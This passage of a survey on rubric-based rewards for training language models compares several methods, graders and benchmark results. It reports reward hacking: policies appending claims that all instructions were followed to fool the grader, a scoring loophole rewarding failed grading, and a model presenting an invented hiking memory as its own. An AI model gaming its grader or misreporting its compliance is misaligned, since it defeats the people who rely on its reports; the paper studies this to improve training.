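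RLCF was the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks. Skywork did worse than RLCF on FollowBench and strict IFEval, but much better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard, which both test general requests. Length explains part of Skywork's AlpacaEval lead, which shrinks from 8.6 points to 4.4 when the scores are corrected for length. A developer who cares more about general appeal than detailed constraints would still have reason to choose Skywork.

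The gains on InFoBench, FollowBench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval all depend on language models' judgments. InFoBench also splits each request into separate requirements, much as the training checklists do. Of the five benchmarks, only IFEval is graded entirely by a program, and the improvement there depends on how strict the scoring is. Loose scoring also accepts an answer if it would pass without its first line, its last line or its bold and italic marks. The checklist-trained model gained 2.3 points under loose scoring and 0.1 under strict scoring, where the researchers warn that small differences are probably noise. The model may therefore have learned to satisfy more constraints while also adding introductions or closing remarks that broke some of them. Skywork's much larger gap between the two scores suggests the same problem to a greater degree.

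Another comparison helps separate the effect of the checklist from that of the 72-billion-parameter grader. The same grader scored each answer as a whole 25 times, using a nearly identical prompt but no checklist. The resulting model scored 76.1 on InFoBench and 28.8 on AlpacaEval, both lower than before training. Training the policy to imitate the grader's own answers also lowered most scores. These results are better evidence for checklists than the comparison with Skywork, because the same larger model was the teacher each time.

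The way the checklists were written also affected the results. Models trained with direct checklists did as well as those trained with candidate-based ones on InFoBench, but scored 2.5 points lower on FollowBench and 3.1 points lower on strict IFEval, where the score fell below its level before training. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a model already trained to follow instructions learns little from a checklist that restates the prompt.

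Checklist training helped most with what FollowBench calls content constraints, which narrow an open question. For example, one question asks how US economic data might affect interest rates and tells the model to consider inflation. The checklist-trained model met all the constraints in 66.4 percent of these cases, up from 60.0 percent, while Skywork training lowered the figure to 52.8 percent. Checklist training without the checking programs also lowered the figure, to 55.2 percent, even though a script can't judge a discussion of inflation.

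Checklists worked less reliably on the base Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training. Its Arena-Hard score fell slightly, from 19.6 to 19.4, and ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations gave a better FollowBench score. Removing the checking programs raised both scores. The paper's claim of uniform improvement holds only for the model that already followed instructions well.

Unlike RLCF, *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) used checklists to grade answers generated during training. It applied GRPO to WildChat requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. With the paper's simplest baseline rubrics, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 17.3 to 24.0 on AlpacaEval, but only from 16.7 to 18.8 after correction for length. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from longer answers. The evaluation was also done by GPT-4.1, a close relative of the training grader.

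### AdvancedIF and a trained grader

Meta put more human work into its rubrics. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), released in November, is a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with prompts and rubrics written by human experts. About a quarter are single prompts with six or more instructions. In the others, the model has to follow instructions from earlier in the conversation or from a system prompt, where a developer gives a chatbot its standing instructions. Whoever wrote a prompt also wrote its rubric, and the annotators kept only prompts that a model had failed.

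For one conversation about hiking in the Ozarks, the rubric requires five to eight hikes, in order of average completion time, with each time in the format "Xhrs Xmins". It also requires the answer to replace two trails from the previous turn. Most of this is easy to check, but a script to check it would have to be written just for this conversation. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) also uses expert rubrics, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt, and argues that rubrics written by language models tend to miss what people mean but don't spell out.

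Experts can't write rubrics for an entire training set, so Meta's training method, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), uses two helper models. Both start from Llama 4 Maverick, which is also the model RIFL trains. The first helper learns to write rubrics from several thousand examples written by experts. This training raised its F1 score for matching the experts' criteria on held-out prompts from 0.64 to 0.79. The rubrics used in RIFL training are therefore synthetic, unlike those in the benchmark.

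The second helper is the grader, whose verdicts determine the reward. Experts judged answers one criterion at a time and recorded a verdict and a reason for each. The grader first learned to imitate these records on about 5,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning on another 14,000 prompts then rewarded it for the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. This reward is verifiable because checking whether two yes-or-no verdicts match takes no judgment. The grader's F1 against human verdicts rose from 0.52 to 0.66 after imitation and to 0.73 after reinforcement learning. That is about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement with the human verdicts.

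### All or nothing

RIFL gives the policy a reward of 1 if the grader finds that an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, rather than averaging the criteria. This rule matches RLCF's definition of an acceptable answer more closely than RLCF's own reward does. He and colleagues compared the all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the fraction of criteria met, and with an even mixture of the two. The scores are the percentages of AdvancedIF answers that met every criterion.

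| Reward | Complex prompts | Earlier turns | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Even mixture | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The paper reports an average of 55.7 for the mixture, but its three category scores average 52.8, the figure shown here. The all-or-nothing reward has the best average, which He and colleagues attribute partly to the benchmark's rule that an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. They also suspect that a fractional reward passes on more of the grader's errors. But the fractional reward did best by far on instructions from earlier turns, while on complex single prompts it left the model about 11 points worse than before training. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

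All-or-nothing grading could help when the grader is unreliable. Suppose the grader judges each of seven criteria correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. An answer that meets all seven earns the reward with probability 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. An answer that misses two earns it with probability 0.1² × 0.9⁵, or 0.6 percent. The policy loses about half the rewards it deserves but almost never gets one for an answer with two faults. This is an improvement if undeserved rewards do more harm than missed ones. But real graders' errors aren't independent, and a phrase that misleads the grader on one criterion may mislead it on all of them.

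The 6.7-point gain on AdvancedIF depends on o3-mini's grading, though o3-mini was not used as a grader during training. The same is true of a smaller gain, from 37.4 to 40.3, on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations. On IFEval, which is scored by a program, the score went from 89.9 to 90.0. He and colleagues regard IFEval as saturated, so this result is little help in judging whether the other gains are real.

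### Answers that certify themselves

Early in the RIFL experiments, the policy began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader. Meta's trained grader was harder to mislead than the original Maverick. One prompt asked for a child's party invitation in the voice of a friendly dragon, with only five exclamation points. The policy trained against the original Maverick wrote an invitation, added a muddled count of its exclamation points, and then rewrote the invitation repeatedly until the text broke off. The policy trained against the improved grader wrote one clean invitation, but used ten exclamation points.

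He and colleagues also added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete last sentence. Without these criteria, a policy writing number jokes for a kindergarten class followed most of the jokes with a note on how well it met the requirements. The researchers report that the criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this with examples rather than counts.

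*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counts such endings. After training with Rubric-ARM, another rubric reward, a policy ended 133 of its 541 IFEval answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these claimed that the answer complied. The untrained policy had 10 such endings and one such claim. The additions broke instructions, and loose scoring restored 12 points of the trained policy's accuracy. Rubric training doesn't inevitably cause this, since policies trained with the paper's own reward had between 15 and 23 such endings and made at most two claims of compliance.

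### A small run with shorter answers

AdvancedIF has also served as training data. In *Autorubric*, which presents an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 321 of AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts. Gemini 3 Flash graded each criterion in a separate call, at a total cost of about $12. The reward was the normalized rubric score, so a response that met only some of the criteria still earned partial credit.

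On 81 other prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30. The answers also became 33 percent shorter, from 1,097 to 733 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), even though padding is a common way to exploit a rubric.

The evidence is thin, though. Rao and Callison-Burch tested ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts and reported the best one, which tends to overstate the gain. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank to 0.023, small enough to be chance. During training, the average answer length fell from 1,158 tokens in the first pass through the data to 782 in the third, then rose to 1,452 in the fifth. The rubric score on the 81 prompts had dropped to 0.629 by step 45, well below where it started. The run shows that a rubric reward doesn't have to lengthen answers, but it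 is weak evidence that the reward shortens them.

### Rubrics for style and feeling

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), a team from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, used rubrics for training on writing tasks, although OpenAI's safety researchers had doubted that rules could capture a good essay. Their August paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describes Rubicon, a system with more than 10,000 rubrics. People wrote some of the rubrics, language models wrote others, and some were written by both together. Each rubric applies to a whole dataset, a type of task or a single prompt. The researchers report that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains.

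A Rubicon rubric consists of dimensions, each with a description, a series of score levels and a weight. In one rubric, for a style called "Plain Narrative", the grader scores voice, content and language from 1 to 5. For voice, the grader looks for "calm acceptance" and "understated emotion", and for language, short, plain sentences and natural rhythm. The grader must also treat any hint of artificiality as a serious failure. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a text meets any of these criteria.

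For strict constraints, Rubicon's rubrics are small Python functions instead. One awards a point if a text contains the word "education". The simplest way to combine scores across dimensions is a weighted sum, but the system can also give less credit for gains on a dimension past a certain level, enlarge the score differences between very good answers, or let one critical failure cancel the whole reward. Huang and colleagues don't report how much each option contributes.

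*Writer-R1* (2026), a later system for open-ended writing, uses a simpler rule that adds up the scores and divides by the maximum possible. If grading fails or returns no valid score, the answer gets 0.4. A failed grading call can therefore give a higher reward than a valid low score, so a policy could raise its reward by writing text that makes grading fail.

Huang and colleagues drew their training data from a private collection of more than 900,000 items. The base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered candidate prompts, and graders scored the answers. They discarded prompts that scored very high, because these left little to learn, and prompts that scored very low, because these were often noisy. They trained on about 5,000 examples in two stages. The first stage focused on following instructions, using programs and fixed rubrics. The second moved to creative and social tasks, using reference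 answers and rubrics written for individual prompts.

The trained model averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.3 before training and 68.1 for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model from late 2024.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing V3 | Fiction | 77.8 | 81.9 | +4.1 |
| WritingBench | Many kinds of writing | 75.7 | 80.1 | +4.5 |
| Judgemark V2 | Grading of creative writing | 56.2 | 69.2 | +13.0 |
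| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence | 73.4 | 79.6 | +6.2 |
| IFEval | Strict constraints | 83.6 | 81.7 | −1.9 |
| Collie | Strict constraints | 35.8 | 40.3 | +4.5 |
| IFScale | Many instructions at once | 54.7 | 60.8 | +6.1 |

The average gain of 5.2 points falls to 3.9 without Judgemark, which measures how well a model grades other models' stories, not how well it writes its own. Language models grade the two writing benchmarks and EQ-Bench3, so the evidence for better writing comes from model judgments of a policy that was also trained on model judgments. Programs check IFEval, Collie and IFScale, and scores improved on two of the three. Huang and colleagues also collected human ratings, but say only that standard benchmarks didn't consistently reflect them.

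They present the training as harmless to other abilities, citing gains of 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 0.8 on AIME 2025, both mathematics competitions. But the model lost 4.3 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 2.7 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average over all five reasoning tests fell slightly, from 73.8 to 73.4.

The paper's examples show a change that the scores don't measure. When a user asks "When in your life have you felt the most alive?", the base model explains that it doesn't have personal experiences and invites the user to share one. The model trained on the plain style describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps in the first person, without saying that it is invented. The rubric rewards an authentic voice and has no criterion for honesty about being a machine. The trained model also seems to have learned the plain style only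 partly, even though the rubric describes it at length. It writes "My body was a symphony of ache", which is far from restrained, everyday language.

### The seesaw effect

Huang and colleagues trained in two stages because training on creative tasks hurt performance on strict ones, and vice versa, which they call the "seesaw effect". Training only on the creativity and empathy rubrics lowered scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, by 6.0 points on Collie and 5.9 on IFEval. Training only on the instruction-following rubrics lowered the score on EQ-Bench3, which tests empathy, by 2.2 points.

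Training on instructions first and creative tasks second kept most of both benefits. The final model gained 6.2 points on EQ-Bench3 and 4.5 on Collie, and lost 1.9 on IFEval. Huang and colleagues say that mixing the task types in a single run often lowered overall performance, but they don't publish scores for such a run, so it is hard to tell how much the order of the stages helped. They call the schedule pragmatic and don't claim to have solved the conflict between the task types.

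## How were rubrics used to train medical and scientific answers?

Rubrics suit medical and scientific answers better than fiction, because many of the criteria concern facts. Two physicians may prefer different wording and still agree that an answer must warn about a drug interaction. Medicine also had many expert rubrics to start from. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark for Chinese medical models, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

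### Points gained and points lost

A HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe content that an answer should not have. In the examples given in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), one criterion adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. About 30 percent of the criteria used in the paper are negative.

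The score adds up the points of every criterion that the answer meets and divides by the total of the positive points:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} p_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j}$$

Here p_j is the number of points for criterion j, and c_j is again the grader's verdict, 1 or 0. As *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a negative criterion lowers the numerator but doesn't count in the denominator.

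In the fever example, suppose the emergency signs are worth 10 points, the dosing 7 and the fluids 3, and recommending aspirin subtracts 9. Answer A covers the first two and recommends aspirin, so it scores (10 + 7 − 9) / 20 = 0.40, compared with 0.59 under the weighted average. An answer that only recommended aspirin would score −0.45, whereas the weighted average can't go below zero.

HealthBench also rewards thoroughness. Agnoli and colleagues used its rubrics to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 54 percent of the points for accuracy but only 22 percent of those for completeness, so omissions explain much of their low overall score of 38 percent.

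### Checking the grader against physicians

GPT-4.1 does the grading. To check it, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these verdicts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for recognizing met and unmet criteria. Physicians did no better when scored against each other. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 and the physicians 0.681.

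The check against physicians' verdicts covers only 34 "consensus criteria", which recur across 3,671 of the conversations and deal with general matters such as referring emergencies and expressing uncertainty. Most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation, and the check doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 grades those. This is a guess, but specific criteria, such as naming a particular drug, may well be easier to grade than general ones.

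Physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about the ones in between. This matters more for training models than for ranking them, because the answers in a GRPO group may often differ in just the ways that physicians disagree about.

Scores also depend on which model does the grading. OpenAI graded its open model gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different grader, and the model's consensus score was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported. HealthBench scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same grader.

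In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which takes its tasks from clinicians' chats with AI. At least three physicians review each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

### From a benchmark to a reward

A HealthBench rubric's score can serve directly as a reward for GRPO. Writing the rubrics is harder. Physicians spent 11 months on HealthBench, as Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) note in *Health-SCORE*, and it covers only 5,000 conversations.

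Gunjal and colleagues published an alternative called Rubrics as Rewards in July 2025. They took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts from existing collections, each with a reference answer from a human expert or a stronger model. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o then used each question and its reference answer to write a rubric. The instructions called for 7 to 20 criteria, depending on the complexity of the question, and the rubrics averaged 7.5.

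One medical prompt describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too quickly is risky. The rubric based on this answer has seven criteria, and the two marked Essential require the right formula and the recommendation of about 150 mEq. The grader doesn't have to know the safe dose because the rubric gives it. But if the reference answer is wrong, the rubric will probably repeat the error, and training will push the policy toward it.

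The last criterion in this rubric is a pitfall that begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". It describes the mistake, while the aspirin criterion in the fever example describes avoiding it. If a grader reads the criterion literally, an answer that recommends all 780 mEq without a warning meets it, and the weighted sum gives that answer 0.9 of a possible 5.3. The instructions to the rubric writer require pitfalls to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". That wording suits the negative weights that the instructions also ask for, but the training formula replaces these with a positive weight. A grader might guess what the criterion is meant to say, and some of the generated pitfalls are worded correctly.

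Rubric writers can add many criteria that don't come from the reference answer. One chemistry question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence saying ethanol is the better solvent. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria comes from that sentence. Another requires the answer to explain how "immulcifiers" could change solubility, copying what looks like a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

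### A single rating or a weighted sum

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted average of separate verdicts explicit aggregation. They compared it with implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Two other rewards served as comparisons. In both, the grader rated the answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, but in one it also saw the reference answer. Implicit aggregation differs from these only in what the grader reads before rating, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of what the rubric contributes.

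The policy was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader. The researchers trained separate policies for medicine and science. They tested the medical ones on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and the science ones on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions. Gunjal and colleagues gave these scores in the first version of their paper:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
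|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Plain rating | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Rating with reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Generic rubric, explicit | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| o3-mini rubrics, explicit | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| o3-mini rubrics, implicit | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The best rubric reward beat the plain rating by 28 percent on HealthBench and 13 percent on GPQA-Diamond. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, the gains are up to 31 percent and 7 percent. These gains are relative, so a 7 percent gain on GPQA-Diamond from a score of about 34 is 2.4 points, or roughly five more questions right.

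The margin over the rating with a reference answer is much smaller, at 31.9 to 31.6 on HealthBench. On GPQA-Diamond, the best rubric reward leads by 0.8 points, but scores varied by about 4 points between test runs. So in this experiment, most of the benefit came from giving the grader something specific to compare the answer with, and a reference answer worked about as well as a rubric.

Implicit aggregation did better than explicit in every pairing. With explicit aggregation and GPT-4o's rubrics, the science policy's score didn't change from its starting value of 30.3. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a grader can balance the criteria to suit each prompt better than fixed weights can. The badly worded pitfalls may also have contributed, because a grader that rates the whole answer can ignore a criterion that makes no sense, while a formula counts it regardless. Implicit aggregation also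 needs only one grading call per answer instead of seven or eight. But it loses one benefit of a rubric, because a single rating doesn't show which criteria the answer failed.

### Who writes the rubric

Because HealthBench includes physicians' rubrics and, for most conversations, a physician-vetted ideal answer, researchers can also use it to test which source of rubrics works best. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on several thousand HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 held-out conversations.

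| Reward used in training | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9 |
| Rating with reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9 |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8 |

Rubrics have a clearer advantage here. Training with rubrics based on reference answers scored 4.2 points higher than training with ratings that used the reference answers directly. Training the policy to imitate the expert answers worked worst, scoring 20.4.

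Writing down what to look for before grading seems to help even when the rubric writer isn't an expert. Rubrics written without reference answers contain no expert knowledge about the particular question, yet the policy scored 8 points higher with them than with a plain rating. In another test by Gunjal and colleagues, Qwen-7B-Instruct, a small model, wrote the rubrics without references. The policy scored 31.9, almost the same as the 32.4 it reached with o3-mini's rubrics. This counts against the explanation that the gain comes from a strong rubric writer passing its own medical knowledge to a weaker grader. GPT-4o did best without references, at 34.2, which is close to the result with physicians' rubrics.

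The result shows that a developer who has good answers may not need to pay experts to write criteria as well. It doesn't establish that models write better rubrics than physicians do. The difference is 1.1 points, and the paper reports 37.2 elsewhere for what appears to be the same setup that scored 35.9 here. The model also relied on the vetted answers, so its rubrics were partly the physicians' work.

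The details of the rubrics had a fairly small effect on the policy's score, which was 37.2 with all criteria. Removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8. Only cutting the rubric down to its Essential criteria lowered the score, to 34.9. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfall criteria added little because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

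### One list for every prompt

The generic rubric in the first experiment applied the same four criteria to every question: an answer should be free of factual errors, cover all essential parts of the question, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs. Training with this rubric did no better on HealthBench than training with a plain rating (24.7 versus 24.9).

That comparison is slightly unfair to the generic list, because it used explicit aggregation and the best prompt-specific rubrics used implicit aggregation. When both used explicit aggregation, o3-mini's rubrics scored only 0.9 points higher. But when Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench conversations and used implicit aggregation throughout, the generic list scored 29.0 and the prompt-specific rubrics scored 37.2.

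They attribute the gap to missing context. In the bicarbonate example, a grader with the prompt-specific rubric looks for about 150 mEq. With the generic list, GPT-4o-mini has to decide whether the answer contains factual errors, which requires already knowing the right dose. It makes the same judgment when it gives a plain rating, so the similar results are not surprising. OpenAI's fixed safety propositions avoided this difficulty because an apology looks much the same whatever the request.

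*Health-SCORE* shows that a fixed list of criteria can work if a model chooses from it. Yang and colleagues grouped the physicians' criteria for one type of HealthBench conversation, which involves tasks such as writing up medical notes, and condensed them into 29 general ones. For each prompt, a language model rates each criterion's relevance and keeps the relevant ones, about 11 on average. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 34.5 on held-out conversations with this method, compared with 32.1 with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt.

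When Yang and colleagues applied all 29 criteria to every prompt, the score was 5.1. One criterion is that the answer "should provide a combination therapy", which is good advice for some patients but not for all. Selecting criteria for each prompt leaves out those that don't apply.

The 29 criteria had an advantage over GPT-4.1's because they came from physicians' rubrics for the same type of conversation as the test. But the method also beat the other automatic rewards on CSEDB, a medical benchmark from a different source with its own expert criteria. Yang and colleagues found the method competitive with training on physicians' full rubrics, so whether criteria fit the prompt may matter more than whether someone wrote them for that prompt.

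### Rubric scores and exam scores

Like InFoBench in the checklist experiments, HealthBench grades answers much as the training reward does. A policy could score well on it by learning to mention many likely points, even if it understands medicine no better.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy without rubric rewards, using ratings with a reference answer instead. It came within 0.3 points of the best rubric-trained policy on HealthBench, which suggests that the rubric format isn't the whole explanation. GPQA-Diamond is a more independent test because it has an answer key, but they used it only on the science policies, where the gain was small. The medical policies had no comparable test.

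In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,166 prompts, 70 percent of which came from the medical prompts of Gunjal and colleagues. Three models from different companies independently wrote criteria, and a fourth kept only those that all three had proposed in some form. The grader scored each criterion 1 if the answer got it right, 0 if the answer left it out and −1 if the answer got it wrong, so a false statement lowered the score more than an omission. If all eight answers to a prompt earned the same reward, a grader compared them in pairs to break the tie.

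| Test | How it is scored | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | Physicians' rubrics | 6.3 | 39.0 |
| DiagnosisArena | Answer key | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| MedMCQA | Answer key | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | Answer key | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| MedXpertQA | Answer key | 16.6 | 17.0 |
| PubMedQA | Answer key | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer key | 42.0 | 59.4 |
| IFEval, loose | Program | 87.3 | 74.7 |

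The score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 of the more difficult HealthBench conversations, rose by almost 33 points. On the five medical tests with an answer key, the average rose by 0.4 points, from 53.9 to 54.3. Nearly all of the 5.8-point gain that the paper reports in its overall medical average comes from HealthBench-Hard.

Training probably taught the model what a good medical answer includes and very little new medicine. That could still be useful, since patients may be better off with a model that tells a parent when to go to hospital, which a multiple-choice exam can't measure. However, the large gain depends entirely on how a language model graded the answers.

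The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't fit this interpretation. The test covers biology, physics and chemistry, so it is odd that mostly medical training raised the score by 17 points while barely changing the results of medical exams. Luck in testing is an unlikely explanation because the score is an average over five test runs, but Zhu and colleagues trained the model only once, so chance variation in training could still explain it. The model also became worse at following exact instructions as its medical answers improved, with its IFEval score falling by almost 13 points.

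Even HealthBench performance doesn't always improve as the training reward rises. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations, and the reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger graders fell.

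## Which parts of the safety design were kept, and which were dropped?

The citations in the 2025 papers on rubric rewards only partly support the idea that these rewards were adapted from OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards.

### Descent and parallel invention

Constitutional AI's influence is the clearest to trace. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) kept its method of comparing answers against written principles and added principles for honesty and helpfulness. SALMON's reward model takes the principles as input along with the answer, so editing the principles changes what it rewards. In early runs, the policy gave high-level advice instead of solutions, praised its own answers, and added unrequested teaching examples. The researchers wrote one principle against each behavior and report that this worked well without new preference data.

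Viswanathan and colleagues cite *SALMON* as the precedent for the universal criterion they added to stop their policy from writing overviews. They trace their main idea, a separate checklist for every request, to work that used model-written checklists to evaluate answers or improve them at inference time. They say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use such checklists in reinforcement learning. Rule-Based Rewards, which they don't cite, had already turned yes/no statements into a reward, so their claim is plausible for prompt-specific checklists but not for yes/no criteria in general.

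Gunjal and colleagues started from verifiable rewards and from evaluation rubrics like HealthBench's. They cite safety work only as concurrent, including *QA-LIGN* (2025), which derives its grading questions from constitutional principles. They don't cite Sparrow, Constitutional AI or Rule-Based Rewards. There is an indirect connection, though, because Andrea Vallone and Alex Beutel of OpenAI co-wrote both the Rule-Based Rewards paper and HealthBench. The two projects therefore weren't entirely separate, but this doesn't prove that the benchmark's design came from the safety grader.

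Of the three papers, Rubicon's acknowledges the most earlier work on rubric-based rewards. Huang and colleagues list Constitutional AI, SALMON and OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, but they don't describe any part of their system as adapted from OpenAI's.

The documented influence of the safety design is limited to the general idea of grading by written principles and the practice of adding a fixed rule against a known hack. The prompt-specific, weighted checklist seems to have developed largely independently, in evaluation research. Chen and colleagues similarly write that independent efforts in evaluation, reinforcement learning and safety "gradually converged" on explicit criteria. However, missing citations are weak evidence of independence, because researchers can absorb an idea without citing it, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* had described a grader with a human-written rubric in March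 2023.

Later papers draw the connection more readily. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) calls Constitutional AI and *SALMON* closely related to rubric rewards, and Shan and Shao treat a prompt-specific rubric as a constitution fitted to a prompt. Safety research now also borrows from work outside safety. *RUBAS* takes rubric rewards from the medical and instruction-following papers and calls their use for agent safety underexplored.

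### The designs side by side

"Dropped" is imprecise, because most of the later designs never had the missing parts, and their developers don't report trying and rejecting them. The table compares Rule-Based Rewards with Rubrics as Rewards, Rubicon and the two main instruction-following methods, RLCF and Meta's RIFL.

| Component | Rule-Based Rewards | RLCF | RIFL | Rubrics as Rewards | Rubicon |
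|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | Researchers, from a safety policy | A language model | A model trained on experts' rubrics | A language model, usually from a reference answer | People, models or both |
| List of criteria | Fixed, 21 propositions | Per prompt, plus one universal criterion | Per prompt, plus two universal criteria | Per prompt | Per dataset, task or prompt |
| Expected answers | Three response types | Open | Open | Open | Open |
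| Human labels for each criterion, to check the grader | Yes, on 518 answers | No | Yes, from experts | No | None reported |
| Weights | Fitted to ranked answers | Assigned by a model | None | Assigned by category | Assigned |
| Combination | Classes that need several propositions together, then a sum | Weighted average | All or nothing | Weighted average or one overall rating | Weighted sum, with an optional veto |
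| Helpfulness reward model alongside | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Each component's role in refusals suggests what might go wrong without it. These are hypotheses drawn from the comparison, since no study appears to have removed the components one at a time.

### A refusal has a short list of faults

OpenAI could use a fixed list because its safety policy called for only three types of response. For a hard refusal, 15 propositions enter the reward. Twelve describe something a good refusal leaves out, such as an insult, a mention of the safety policy or any extra content. Two describe something it must include, the apology and the statement of inability. The last, partial compliance, belongs to no class. Such a list can be nearly complete because two short sentences can go wrong in few other ways.

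A medical answer can give a wrong dose, invent a drug interaction or misread a test result, and each of these mistakes has countless versions, so rubric writers mostly list what an answer should include. The medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues contains about 155,000 criteria, of which only 13 percent are pitfalls. The safety list consisted mainly of absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of something, while the medical rubrics consist mainly of presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something. If that difference matters, training should make answers more complete but not more accurate, because a rubric does not penalize errors it doesn't list.

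A longer fixed list still can't cover the details of every task. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, into 329 criteria on matters such as overstated certainty and overly harsh feedback. Many of them rarely or never applied in the experiments, which used 89. Even a list of that size can't include the right dose of bicarbonate for a particular patient. Sun and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty in 2023, when they graded each answer on three principles drawn at random. They found that the most useful principles depended on the problem and called for research on choosing principles to suit the task.

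Prompt-specific rubrics solve this problem, but each one describes a good answer to a single question, so they may all miss bad habits that can appear in any answer, such as padding or self-praise. RLCF and RIFL both needed universal criteria to close this gap.

The switch from human-written to model-written criteria also matters. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have deliberated and agreed on a safety policy before anyone writes a proposition. When a language model writes 155,000 criteria, people can't review most of them. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a rubric with a missing or irrelevant criterion can produce a misleading reward even when the grader's written feedback reads well.

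### Checking the grader

A fixed list of propositions also made the grader easier to test. Once OpenAI's researchers had confirmed that it could recognize an apology, they could rely on that for every later refusal. They also had good reason to check each proposition separately, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. Average accuracy rose from 68 percent with their small grader to 75 percent with the medium one, but accuracy on whether an answer stated an inability to comply, one of the main features of a refusal, fell from 94 to 29 percent.

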